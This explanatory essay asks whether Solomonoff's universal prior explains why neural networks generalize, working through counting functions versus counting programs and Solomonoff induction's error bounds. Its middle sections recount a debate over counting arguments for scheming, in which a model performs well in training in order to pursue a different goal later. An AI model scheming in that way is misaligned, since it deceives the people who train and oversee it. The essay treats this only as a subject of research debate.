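# Does the universal prior justify expectations about how neural networks generalize?

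## What is the universal prior, and what about neural networks is it meant to explain?

The universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to things before seeing any evidence about them. It gives every computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and it gives every possible output the combined weight of the programs that produce it. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed it in 1960 as a general starting point for learning from data. Some researchers now use it to explain why neural networks, the technology behind most current AI systems, do well on data they weren't trained on, while others think networks don't resemble it at all.

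A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples, the training data. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. Because the network is meant to give good answers on new examples, developers hold some examples back from training as test data. A network overfits when it fits the training data but does much worse on new data from the same source.

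A perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, cats and trucks. With the standard safeguards against overfitting switched off, one network with about 1.65 million weights labelled every training picture correctly and got 85.75% of the test pictures right (the safeguards added about three points). They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same network again. It again matched every training label, but it scored 9.78% on the test pictures, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

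So the network had room to memorise the whole training set, yet training on the real labels still produced a function that worked on new pictures. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this kind of harmless perfect fit "benign interpolation" and explain why it is a problem for classical learning theory. On that theory, a learner can be expected to do well on new data when it chooses from a small stock of functions, because a member of a small stock is unlikely to match many examples by luck. But the network also matched random labels, which a learner with a small stock could not have done. The explanation therefore has to concern which of the many fitting functions training arrives at.

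*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies a case small enough to count the functions that fit the training data. Its networks learn functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. If the right answers for 64 of the inputs are fixed, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) still agree with all of them. These functions give every possible pattern of answers on the other 64 inputs, so a learner that picks one of them at random does no better on those inputs than tossing a coin.

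A learner that does better than chance must favour some of the functions that fit its data over others, and whatever makes it do so is called its inductive bias. People have inductive biases too, though they hardly notice them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, whose value is 4 at 4, 8 at 8, and 11 at 11. Most people would guess that its value at 0 is 0. Yet 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and equal shares of them give each of the 19 possible answers. One of them is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, keeping only the remainder after division by 19, and its value at 0 is 9. Nothing in the data favours the obvious guess over the cubic, so the preference comes from the person guessing. The question about neural networks is what produces such preferences in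 them.

### Functions, programs and weight settings

A preference has to be a preference over something, and it is easy to slide between different kinds of thing here.

A function here is the complete table of which output goes with which input. For the seven-digit problem, that table is a list of 128 ones and zeros. A program, or algorithm, is one way of computing a function, and different programs can compute the same function. Take the function whose output is 1 when at least four of the seven digits are 1. One program for it counts the ones, another sorts the digits and returns the middle digit, and a third stores all 128 answers and looks them up.

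A weight setting gives a value for every weight in a network. For a fixed architecture, each setting determines exactly one function, and a great many settings determine the same one. Researchers call this mapping from settings to functions the parameter-function map.

Some functions have more programs that compute them than others, and the same is true of the weight settings of a neural network. If we assign a weight to each program, adding up the weights of all the programs that compute each function gives an induced prior over functions. Similarly, Mingard and colleagues define the prior of a function as the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it. These induced priors can be very different from a uniform prior over functions, and a 2024 dispute about what counting can predict centered on this difference. The case for comparing networks with the universal prior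 begins with the fact that drawing either a program or a weight setting at random produces a distribution over functions.

### Coin flips into a computer

The definition of the universal prior starts with a choice of universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program if it has enough memory. The chosen machine, called the reference machine, could be an abstract device or an ordinary programming language.

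Programs for it are strings of bits, with one restriction. They must be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can tell from the bits already read that the program is complete. It follows that no valid program is the opening stretch of another. The restriction costs little. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a simple way to make any string of n bits self-delimiting by putting a coded statement of its length in front, which adds about 2 log n bits. (Logarithms here are to base 2.)

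Now flip a fair coin each time the machine reads a new bit. The flips spell out one particular program of length L with probability 2^-L, a factor of one half for each bit. A ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts, a twenty-bit program about once in a million. Because no program is the beginning of another, a run of flips cannot spell out two programs at once, and the probabilities of different programs simply add. The universal prior of an output x is the total:

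m(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p that output x

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, relate this formula to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that is consistent with the observations, and the formula gives a weight above zero to every output that some program produces. Ockham's razor favours simple explanations, and the formula gives the most weight to outputs with short programs. The weights of all outputs add up to less than 1, because some sequences of coin flips produce programs that never stop.

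Those endless programs also make the universal prior incomputable, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt. We can approach m(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that halts with output x, but we have no general way to tell how far the total still is from m(x).

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that starts with the universal prior and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which each program produces a fixed sequence. Updating then means removing every program whose output contradicts the data and rescaling the weights of the rest. The probability assigned to each possible next symbol is the total weight of the remaining programs that output it next.

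The universal prior applies to functions as well as to text. The function table of the seven-digit problem is a string of 128 bits, so the prior assigns it a probability, and we can update on 64 known entries just as we would on the first 64 symbols of a sequence.

### Total weight and the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two machines. This length is the same for every object, but for small objects it can be much larger than K itself.

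Solomonoff at first proposed using only the shortest description, so an object whose shortest description has N binary digits would get the probability 2^-N. But he also saw a case for counting longer descriptions. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes his view that where a sequence has several descriptions, "each of these methods should be given *some* weight". At first glance, the two proposals could give very different probabilities, because an object with no short description might still get a large total from a huge number of long ones.

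For finite objects this cannot happen. By Leonid Levin's coding theorem, published in 1974, m(x) equals 2^-K(x) up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine but not on x. The lower bound holds because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The upper bound holds because, as *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) states, if k programs of length n all produce x, then some program of about n − log k bits also produces it. For example, if 1,024 programs of 100 bits produce x, so does one of roughly 90 bits, plus a fixed overhead.

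The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) builds the short program outright:

1. Run all programs side by side, and for each output keep a running total of the weight found so far.
2. Whenever the total for x passes a new power of one half, reserve for x a fresh stretch of the line from 0 to 1, half as long as that power.
3. The stretches reserved for x never add up to more than m(x), and the totals for all outputs never add up to more than 1, so the line does not run out.
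4. To specify x, give the binary address of its longest stretch. The address takes at most −log m(x) + 4 bits.

If x has a large total weight, its stretch is long and therefore has a short address. That address and the fixed procedure for decoding it together form a program for x. The same notes derive a further consequence, that the number of shortest programs for any object is below some fixed bound.

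The theorem applies to finite objects, meaning anything a program can print in full before it stops, including the table of a function on a finite set of inputs. To predict a sequence that keeps growing, theorists use another version of the universal prior, usually written M, which adds up the weights of all programs whose output *begins* with x, whether or not they stop. Levin conjectured that M would match the shortest such program equally well. Péter Gács proved otherwise, as *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* recounts, and only a somewhat looser bound holds. An argument that swaps "total weight" for "shortest program" is therefore safe for a classifier on a fixed list of inputs, but needs more care for a model that continues an open-ended sequence.

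### Two strings compared

One string of 1,000 bits might alternate (010101...), while another might come from flipping a coin. If coin flips went straight to the output, each string would have the same probability, 2^-1000. Passing the flips through a computer first gives the two strings different probabilities.

Suppose that on some reference machine the instruction "repeat 01 this many times" takes 80 bits and the instruction "print what follows" takes 20. These two figures are invented, and the rest follow from Grünwald and Vitányi's self-delimiting code. The number 500 takes 15 bits, so the alternating string has a program of 95 bits. The coin-flip string has no pattern to exploit, so its program must contain the whole string. That program is 1,039 bits long, with 20 for the instruction, 19 to mark the string's length and 1,000 for the string itself. The table repeats the calculation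 for shorter strings.

| Length of string | Program that repeats 01 | Program that quotes the string | Weight of alternating string relative to patternless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 85 bits | 37 bits | about 1 |
| 128 bits | 91 bits | 163 bits | 2^72, about 5 × 10^21 |
| 1,000 bits | 95 bits | 1,039 bits | 2^944, about 10^284 |

The coin-flip string almost certainly has no undiscovered short program, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. This does not depend on the invented figures. Grünwald and Vitányi show that fewer than one string in 2^k can have a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. So on any machine, fewer than one in a million 1,000-bit strings has a program under 980 bits. Even if the coin-flip string had a 980-bit program, the alternating string would still be about 10^266 times as probable under the universal prior,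 give or take the constant factor in the coding theorem.

The ten-bit row shows the idea's limits for short strings. Quoting ten bits takes a shorter program than describing their pattern, so the alternating string gains nothing from being regular. A machine with a short built-in instruction for alternation would change that row completely but hardly affect the last one. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" for this reason.

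The middle row matches the size of the functions that Mingard and colleagues studied. If the 128 inputs are listed in numerical order, an alternating table represents the function that returns the last of an input's seven binary digits. A function picked at random would almost always have a patternless table. Even without any examples, the universal prior gives the alternating table enormously more probability than any one patternless table.

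### Three claims in one

The universal prior is invoked to explain why neural networks generalize. According to this explanation, patterns in real data tend to have short programs, and training tends to find functions with short programs, so the functions it finds tend to be right about new data. People who invoke the prior this way may be relying on any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

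The most abstract claim is that the universal prior is a good ideal, the right starting point for a learner with unlimited computing power. Ebtekar and colleagues hold that it is, at least once the reference machine has access to all the learner's background information. Sterkenburg (2026) doubts this in *Solomonoff Induction*. He points out that different reference machines give different predictors and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another, and that any method someone can actually run loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. This disagreement is about what justifies a prediction, so experiments on neural networks will not settle it.

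Experiments and proofs can help answer the separate question of whether networks resemble the universal prior. Mingard and colleagues report that small networks with random weights strongly favour simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the overall size of a network's weights small, a common practice in training, amounts to a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues are more cautious about networks than about the ideal, and consider it an open question whether the bias extends to all short programs. Sterkenburg points out that any prediction method a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of reference machine. Saying that networks approximate Solomonoff induction therefore tells us very little unless we also specify which machine and how closely.

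The remaining claim is that forecasts made from the universal prior carry over to networks. This is the claim with practical consequences, particularly for out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Two functions can agree on all inputs that resemble the training data and differ on others. A forecast from the prior then depends on which function has the shorter program, and a network whose bias only loosely resembles the prior may not favour the same one. Suppose a network's bias toward each function matched the universal prior to within a factor of 2^20, about a million. That would be a very close match compared with the 10^284 in the table. But if the two functions' shortest programs were 91 and 100 bits long, the prior would favour the first by a factor of only about 2^9, so the network could still favour either.

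## Why does counting functions predict overfitting when counting programs does not?

In February 2024, AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay called *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A counting argument starts from the premise that most possible models have some property, and infers that training will probably produce a model with that property. The essay argues against a counting argument for scheming, in which a model performs well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Its main objection is a parody that applies the same form of argument to overfitting and reaches a conclusion known to be false.

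The parody is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new data. So more networks overfit than generalize, and we should expect training to produce one that overfits. Belrose and Pope point out that people used to believe this. A popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, makes the case with polynomials, noting that infinitely many pass through any given set of data points and almost all of those predict other points terribly.

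Belrose and Pope used the example of a 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the sum can take 19,999 values, from 0 to 19,998. A function here is a table with 100 million entries, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set contained 992 problems, and fixing those entries still leaves about 10^430,096,561 tables. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of these tables that get more than half of the test problems right, but the software rounded the answer to zero. A rough upper bound is one in 10^184,000,000. If training picked a fitting table at random, no network would ever have learned to add, yet networks trained on this problem do generalize.

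Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers with an extra reward for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored under 53% on the test data, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same problem reached 98.5%, so it avoided the bad functions even though networks could represent them, often at weight settings close to the good ones.

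### A uniform prior over functions learns nothing

The parody is right that the overfitting tables are more numerous, but it errs in turning these numbers into probabilities by treating every table as equally likely. Ebtekar and colleagues show by counting that a learner who makes this assumption learns nothing from the data about unseen inputs. Suppose a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and we have seen its value at m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. If we choose an unseen input and fix any answer for it, n − m − 1 entries remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give that answer. Each answer therefore has probability 1/k, whatever the data were.

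This is the simplest of the "no free lunch" theorems, which limit what a learner can achieve without an inductive bias. More data would not help. In the example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18, someone who had seen 18 of the 19 values, each equal to its input, would still give the last value only a 1 in 19 chance of equaling its input.

Setting some data aside for testing doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who randomly draws functions that fit the training data and tests each on held-out examples until one passes. That function matches the held-out examples because the statistician selected it for matching them, and its values on all other inputs are as random as before.

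So a learner that began with equal weights on all addition tables would overfit. It would get about 5,000 of the 100 million unseen sums right, by luck. Networks do much better, so Belrose and Pope conclude that training is "not doing anything like sampling uniformly at random" from the functions that fit.

### Counting bit strings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended counting arguments about scheming, replied in a comment on the essay that it had counted the wrong things. He would count the infinitely long bit strings that a computer could read as programs.

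Hubinger compares two programs. One captures the pattern in the data, takes n bits, and stops. The other memorizes the data, using 2n bits for its core logic and m more to specify what it does on unseen inputs. Counting functions favors memorizing, because the short program gives only one function while the long one gives up to 2^m. Counting programs favors the short one, because a fair comparison gives both the same number of bits, 2n + m. The short program uses only n of them, and the other n + m can take any values without changing what it does. So 2^(n+m) strings run the short program and only 2^m run some version of the long one, a ratio of 2^n for any m.

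Ignored bits work like comments in source code. Hubinger points out that many programs implement the same straight line fitted to data, because one can take the simplest program for the line and keep adding comments.

The effect can be seen in a machine small enough to list in full. Suppose a function has four possible inputs and returns 0 or 1 for each, which gives 16 possible tables of answers. The machine reads five bits. If the first bit is 0, it returns the second bit for every input and ignores the other three. If the first bit is 1, the remaining four bits are the table.

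| Function (answers to the four inputs) | Strings beginning with 0 | Strings beginning with 1 | Share of all 32 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 8 | 1 | 9/32 |
| 1111 | 8 | 1 | 9/32 |
| Each of the other 14 | 0 | 1 | 1/32 |

Suppose the answers to the first three inputs are all 0. Two tables fit, 0000 and 0001. If we count tables, the fourth answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But nine strings produce 0000 and only one produces 0001, so a learner that gives all 32 strings equal weight generalizes, predicting that the fourth answer is 0 with probability 90%.

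A given program of L bits begins a fraction 2^-L of all infinite bit strings. This is also the program's weight in the universal prior, so Hubinger's count and the universal prior are the same.

### What it costs to memorize 992 sums

Counting programs gives a very different result for the addition example. Specifying one of 19,999 possible answers takes log₂ 19,999 bits, or about 14.3, so specifying 992 unrelated answers takes about 14,173 bits. A program that adds two numbers might take a few hundred. The exact number depends on the reference machine, so this example uses 300.

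To estimate the weight of memorizing, we can imagine an instruction that means "treat what follows as the table". Every table is then equally likely, and the share of tables that match all 992 training answers is 19,999^-992, or about 2^-14,173. That is the combined weight of all 10^430,096,561 tables that fit, before we account for the length of the instruction itself. The addition program has a weight of 2^-300, which is larger by a factor of 2^13,873, or roughly 10^4,176. The enormous number of bad tables makes no difference because they all share the same small weight.

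Each further training example divides the weight of the memorizing programs by 19,999 and doesn't change the weight of the addition program. With only a few examples, though, memorizing takes fewer bits than the addition program. The two are equal when 14.3 bits per example add up to that program's length.

| Assumed length of the addition program | Examples needed to overtake memorizing | Lead after 992 examples |
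|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 7 | 2^14,073 |
| 300 bits | 21 | 2^13,873 |
| 1,000 bits | 70 | 2^13,173 |
| 5,000 bits | 350 | 2^9,173 |

A bad guess about the program's length therefore matters little in this case. The addition program could be 14,000 bits long, nearly two kilobytes, and still be favored over memorizing. But with ten training problems and a 300-bit addition program, counting programs also predicts overfitting. And if someone assigned the answers at random, as Zhang and colleagues did with image labels, there would almost certainly be no program much shorter than one that memorizes them, however many training problems there were.

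The margin is smaller for the function on the numbers 0 to 18. Ebtekar and colleagues built a rival to the obvious guess, "return the input", from the three observed inputs: the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). Each of those inputs takes about 4.2 bits to state, so the cubic's program is roughly 13 bits longer, plus whatever the extra multiplications add. On an ordinary machine, the universal prior therefore favours the obvious guess by a factor of at least several thousand. This preference is sensible but fragile, because a slightly eccentric choice of reference machine could reverse it, whereas no such choice could plausibly reverse a lead of 2^13,873.

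### Fitting the data and then returning a constant

Belrose and Pope also parodied arguments from simplicity. In their parody, an overfitting network can do something very simple outside the training data, such as returning the same number every time, while a generalizing network has to do something complicated there. Overfitting is therefore simpler, so training should favor it. Since training doesn't, they conclude that we should reject arguments of this form, including the argument that scheming models are likely because their goals can be simple.

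Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming was the essay's main target, replied in the comments that fitting the training data and then switching to a quite different function did not strike him as simple at all. Comparing program lengths supports this. A program that treats the 992 training problems differently from all others must be able to recognise them. If they were picked at random from the 100 million possible problems, specifying them takes about 17,900 bits. The program must also produce the right answers to them. Storing those answers would take a further 14,173 bits, and code to add the two numbers would be shorter. The shortest program of this kind therefore contains the whole addition program and a 17,900-bit list of when to use it, so the universal prior gives it far less weight than addition alone.

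The parody does succeed for very small training sets. With seven examples, a list of the questions and answers takes about 274 bits, fewer than the 300 assumed for addition. With eight, the list takes about 312 bits, and addition is shorter from then on.

The result also depends on the training problems being picked at random. Suppose the training set were instead all 992 pairs with a first number below 32 and a second number below 31. Then a program could add when both numbers are below those limits and return 0 otherwise, and checking the limits might take only 50 bits. Plain addition would still be shorter, but its advantage would shrink from a factor of 2^17,900 to about 2^50. The parody fails by a wide margin when new problems come from the same source as the training problems, which is the situation "overfitting" describes, but for problems from a different source, the margin depends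 on how many bits a program needs to describe the difference.

### Uniform or induced

Every prior over programs also induces a prior over functions, like the one in the last column of the table for the five-bit machine. Conversely, coin flips give a uniform prior over functions if the machine only copies them into the function's table of outputs. So we can't conclude that priors over functions are bad and priors over programs are good. The dispute is over whether to use a uniform prior over functions or an induced one, and then over which machine or mechanism induces it.

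Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the same choice with a biological analogy. In an infinite population of creatures, each is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Every day the creatures receive one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. If the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day. If the functions instead arose from small circuits assembled at random, the function that returns its input was common from the start, so the survivors do much better. Selection is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the starting population arose.

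In the comments, Belrose brought up the prior over functions that results from drawing a network's weights at random. For very wide networks, theorists can describe this prior as a neural network Gaussian process. She wrote that, under weak assumptions, it favours low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. One might call this inductive bias a preference for simplicity, but it isn't defined in terms of program length. So she could accept that networks have a non-uniform prior over functions and still deny that it resembles the universal prior.

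### What the two sides agreed on

Some of the argument in the comments came from a misunderstanding about what was being counted. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had seen a draft of the essay, said it had plainly explained the mistake in both counting arguments, which was to count functions instead of parameterizations (settings of a network's weights). He thought the published essay was weaker because it replaced this explanation with a general attack on treating possibilities as equally likely. Hubinger replied that he would have been much happier with the draft's version, and agreed that a counting argument run directly over functions "won't work". Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, called measuring bits in function space "crazy" and wrote that the people making counting arguments had never intended to count functions.

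Turner was not so sure about that. Hubinger had once said in a talk that there was essentially only one model of a certain well-behaved kind, which makes little sense as a count of weight settings, since many settings compute the same function. Hubinger replied that the talk was simplified. He said he would gladly run a count over the actual weight settings of neural networks, but that nobody understood the space well enough to do it effectively. Turner said this was basically his position too.

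The reasoning in the essay does correspond to a well-defined mathematical object, contrary to one of Hubinger's charges. Turner objected that the set of functions that label all the training data correctly is easy to define, and Greenblatt accepted this for functions that a network can represent. The no-free-lunch count is a theorem about exactly such a set. The uniform prior over addition tables is also well defined, but it is a bad description of how networks learn.

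Hubinger was more convincing when he said that a formalism that predicts overfitting is a bad formalism for neural networks. His argument is somewhat circular, because he also proposed choosing the reference machine so that its prior generalizes about as well as machine learning does. Predicting generalization can't fully count as a success for a theory chosen partly on that basis. This circularity matters little in the addition example, because any machine on which addition takes fewer than about 14,000 bits gives the same result. It could matter a great deal when two candidate programs have similar lengths.

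### Are coin flips a form of indifference?

Belrose rejected the principle of indifference itself, not just its use in counting functions. The principle assigns equal probability to every possible outcome unless there is a reason to favour some of them. Belrose and Pope argue that it seems right for dice only because people design dice to behave that way. Elsewhere, its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If every orientation of a die in space were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on their corners. If we count only two outcomes, that something happens or that it doesn't, everything has a probability of 50%. The addition example fits this objection fairly well, since equal weights on tables imply overfitting, while equal weights on bit strings imply generalization.

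Carlsmith defended counting as a guide for someone who knows nothing else. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, it seems odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Carlsmith thought it was similarly reasonable, before anyone had trained a network, to put substantial probability on overfitting. This is a fair defence of modest uncertainty, but not of a uniform prior over tables, which gives a probability below 10^-184,000,000 to the network getting even half of the unseen sums right.

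Hubinger claimed that his own count applied indifference precisely, because it treats all infinite bit strings alike. Belrose replied that no normalized probability measure can give equal probability to every infinite bit string. She wrote that the universal prior gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs, which is a substantive assumption about what is likely. Hubinger answered that she had misunderstood where the prior comes from. He said it treats only the two values of each new bit the machine reads as equally likely, and the exponential weighting follows from that. Belrose said she knew the derivation and still wouldn't call the result an indifference prior. She attributed the bias toward short programs to the requirement that programs halt, though she allowed that the disagreement might be about terminology.

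Hubinger was closer to right about the mathematics. Fair coin flips do define a normalized probability measure over infinite strings. Each string has probability zero, and all prefixes of the same length are equally likely. The bias doesn't depend on halting either. In the version of the universal prior that Ebtekar and colleagues use, programs need not halt, and one that reads L bits still has a weight of 2^-L. But no probability distribution can give every finite program the same positive probability, because there are infinitely many of them.

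But Belrose's broader point still holds. Treating bits equally favors some functions over others only when a machine interprets the bits, and indifference gives no basis for choosing the machine. Hubinger acknowledged that the choice of universal machine was a real question.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that when one variable explains another, we may apply the principle of indifference only to the explanatory variable. Belrose and Pope discuss this restriction but do not accept it. A network's weights determine its function, so the restriction would let us treat weight settings, but not functions, as equally likely. It would not obviously let us do the same for the bits of a program, because ordinary training never draws a program at random. Belrose preferred to drop indifference altogether and use the actual distribution from which engineers draw a network's initial weights.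 Since that distribution is a known fact about the procedure, she thinks an argument based on it is no longer a counting argument.

### Fixed circuits and programs of any length

Belrose's other objection was that programs for a universal machine are the wrong model. Deep learning, she wrote, searches over "parameters of an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime", not over programs of varying length. Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example. The five-bit machine is an example, since all its programs have the same length. The constant functions still have the most programs because those programs ignore three of the bits, so a fixed size is no obstacle in itself. Researchers have to measure or prove whether a network's spare weights behave like ignored bits, free to vary without changing the function.

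Hubinger made only limited claims for the universal prior. He called Kolmogorov complexity "clearly egregiously wrong" about some aspects of networks, and said he probably wouldn't have mentioned Solomonoff induction if he hadn't been answering this essay. He compared a formalism to a proof checker, which catches invalid steps but doesn't check whether the assumptions are true. Belrose thought an obviously incorrect formalism was much worse than none.

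Network size is another test of the two ways of counting. Larger networks can represent more functions, most of which do badly on new data, so counting functions implies that larger networks should generalize worse. But Belrose and Pope report that, with suitably scaled training settings, wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse. Counting programs fits this result better, but only partly. If the five-bit machine read seven bits and ignored the extra two, each function would have four times as many strings but the same share of the total, so this kind of extra capacity would neither hurt nor help generalization.

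When a commenter asked why larger networks do better, Hubinger suggested that they can run algorithms that need more computation, so the limit on computation matters less and the preference for simplicity matters more. He added that if Occam's razor is right, a learner generalizes exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior, so larger networks must approximate one better. Experiments could test his suggestion about computation, but in arguing from Occam's razor, he assumes the link between generalization and simplicity that Belrose was asking him to establish.

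## What does Solomonoff induction guarantee about its predictions?

Hubinger assumed in the argument from Occam's razor that favouring short programs leads to good predictions. For Solomonoff induction, this can be proved in a few lines.

The theorem measures errors by log loss. In each round, a predictor gives every possible next symbol a probability. If the symbol that appears had probability p, the predictor loses −log p bits. That is zero bits if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and ten bits if p was 1/1,024. Multiplying these probabilities across rounds gives the probability that the predictor assigned to the whole sequence x at the start, so its total loss on x is −log of that probability.

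### A fixed budget of error

Suppose the data come from a process that some program can simulate. If the process is random, the program gets its randomness from extra coin flips. Let K be the length of the shortest such program, and let μ(x) be the probability that the process produces data beginning with x.

Now feed coin flips to the reference machine. With probability 2^-K, the first flips spell out that shortest program. The later flips then drive the simulation, whose output begins with x with probability μ(x). There are other ways to get x as well, so the universal prior M satisfies

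M(x) ≥ 2^-K × μ(x)

Theorists call this property domination. Taking −log of both sides gives

total loss of Solomonoff induction ≤ total loss of a predictor that knows the process + K

The extra term does not depend on the length of the data. If the shortest program for the process has 200 bits, a predictor that knew the process from the start would do better by at most 200 bits in total. Over a million rounds, that is an average of at most 0.0002 bits per round.

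We can also bound the number of bad rounds. The true probabilities have the lowest possible expected loss, so the expected excess loss in any round, given the data so far, is never negative. These expected excesses add up to at most 200 bits on average, so the expected number of rounds with one above 0.1 bit is at most 200 / 0.1 = 2,000. The chance of more than 200,000 such rounds is below 1%.

If the process involves no randomness, the loss is zero for a predictor that knows the process, so Solomonoff induction loses at most 200 bits in total on a 200-bit process. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this happens at most 200 times.

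Solomonoff's own version of the theorem used the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this version as the main justification for using his method on long sequences of low complexity. For a 200-bit process, the formula in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* gives an upper bound of about 13,900 on the expected number of rounds in which a predicted probability is off by more than 0.1.

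### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds even if each symbol depends on all the earlier ones, in any way that a program can simulate. Classical learning theory, by contrast, usually assumes that training examples are independent draws from one source.

The guarantee requires a computable source, at least when we read it as a claim about finding the truth. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish as saying that, as far as he knows, nature is not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. But the inequality holds for every individual sequence, whatever produced it, even an adversary, so μ can also stand for a rival predictor. On this reading, K limits the regret, which is how much more Solomonoff induction loses than the rival on the same data.

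Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper regret bound. Up to a constant that depends on the reference machine, a rival's advantage over the learner is at most the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the learner's background information. A rival with next year's share prices in its code could therefore predict them much better than the learner, but a billion random bits would make a rival's program far longer without giving it such an advantage.

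Under measures other than log loss, the total excess can keep growing. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives a bound for any loss between 0 and 1 per round, such as counting wrong guesses. If the informed predictor's expected loss is L, the excess is at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D is K times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 139 for a 200-bit process. For such a process, if the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 2,630 more. If the informed predictor makes a million, the limit is about 23,800 more, which is a much smaller proportion.

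The theorem also concerns a learner that predicts one step at a time and sees the right answer after each step. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the result extends to predictions several steps ahead. Even then, the learner keeps receiving the right answers. A network whose weights stay fixed after training receives them only if they are part of its input.

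Finally, the guarantee is weak until the data are much longer than K. A predictor that gives both values of every bit a probability of 1/2 loses exactly n bits on n bits of data. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions than coin tossing for the first 200 bits from a process whose shortest program is 200 bits long. If the shortest program for some source of text were a billion bits long, the same would be true of the first billion bits of text.

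### The errors can come late

A 200-bit bound on total excess loss allows an excess of 0.1 bit in each of 2,000 rounds. It also allows a single round in which the predictor gave the symbol that appeared a probability of 2^-200. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states that this kind of result does not show when the deviations occur.

Suppose a source outputs 0 until some arbitrary round near the millionth and 1 from then on. Solomonoff induction soon assigns high probability to 0, because a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that also specifies when to switch. Specifying the switch takes at least about 20 bits, so the predictor gives the first 1 a probability of roughly one in a million or less, even after nearly a million good predictions. The theorem still holds, because K includes the description of the switch.

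Rathmanner and Hutter report that, for sequences without randomness, Solomonoff induction gives the wrong symbol a probability below 1/t in round t, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. This convergence is fast by most standards, but the exceptional rounds can fall anywhere. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* explains that no ordinary rate of convergence follows because the errors need not shrink steadily.

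The data already seen can tighten the bound on future errors. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) replace K with the complexity of the process given the data so far, plus a term that depends on how untypical those data are of the process. If the data have revealed most of the process, the bound on the remaining errors is small. In the switching example, though, the zeros don't show when the switch will come, so the bits that describe it still count toward the bound. The same is true whenever two hypotheses agree on everything seen so far and differ only on later inputs.

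### No computable predictor is universal

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which sought formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg gives a short modern version of the proof.

For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. In each round, we run the predictor on the sequence so far and append a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor's log loss is at least one bit in every round, while a rival that predicts each appended bit with certainty has zero loss.

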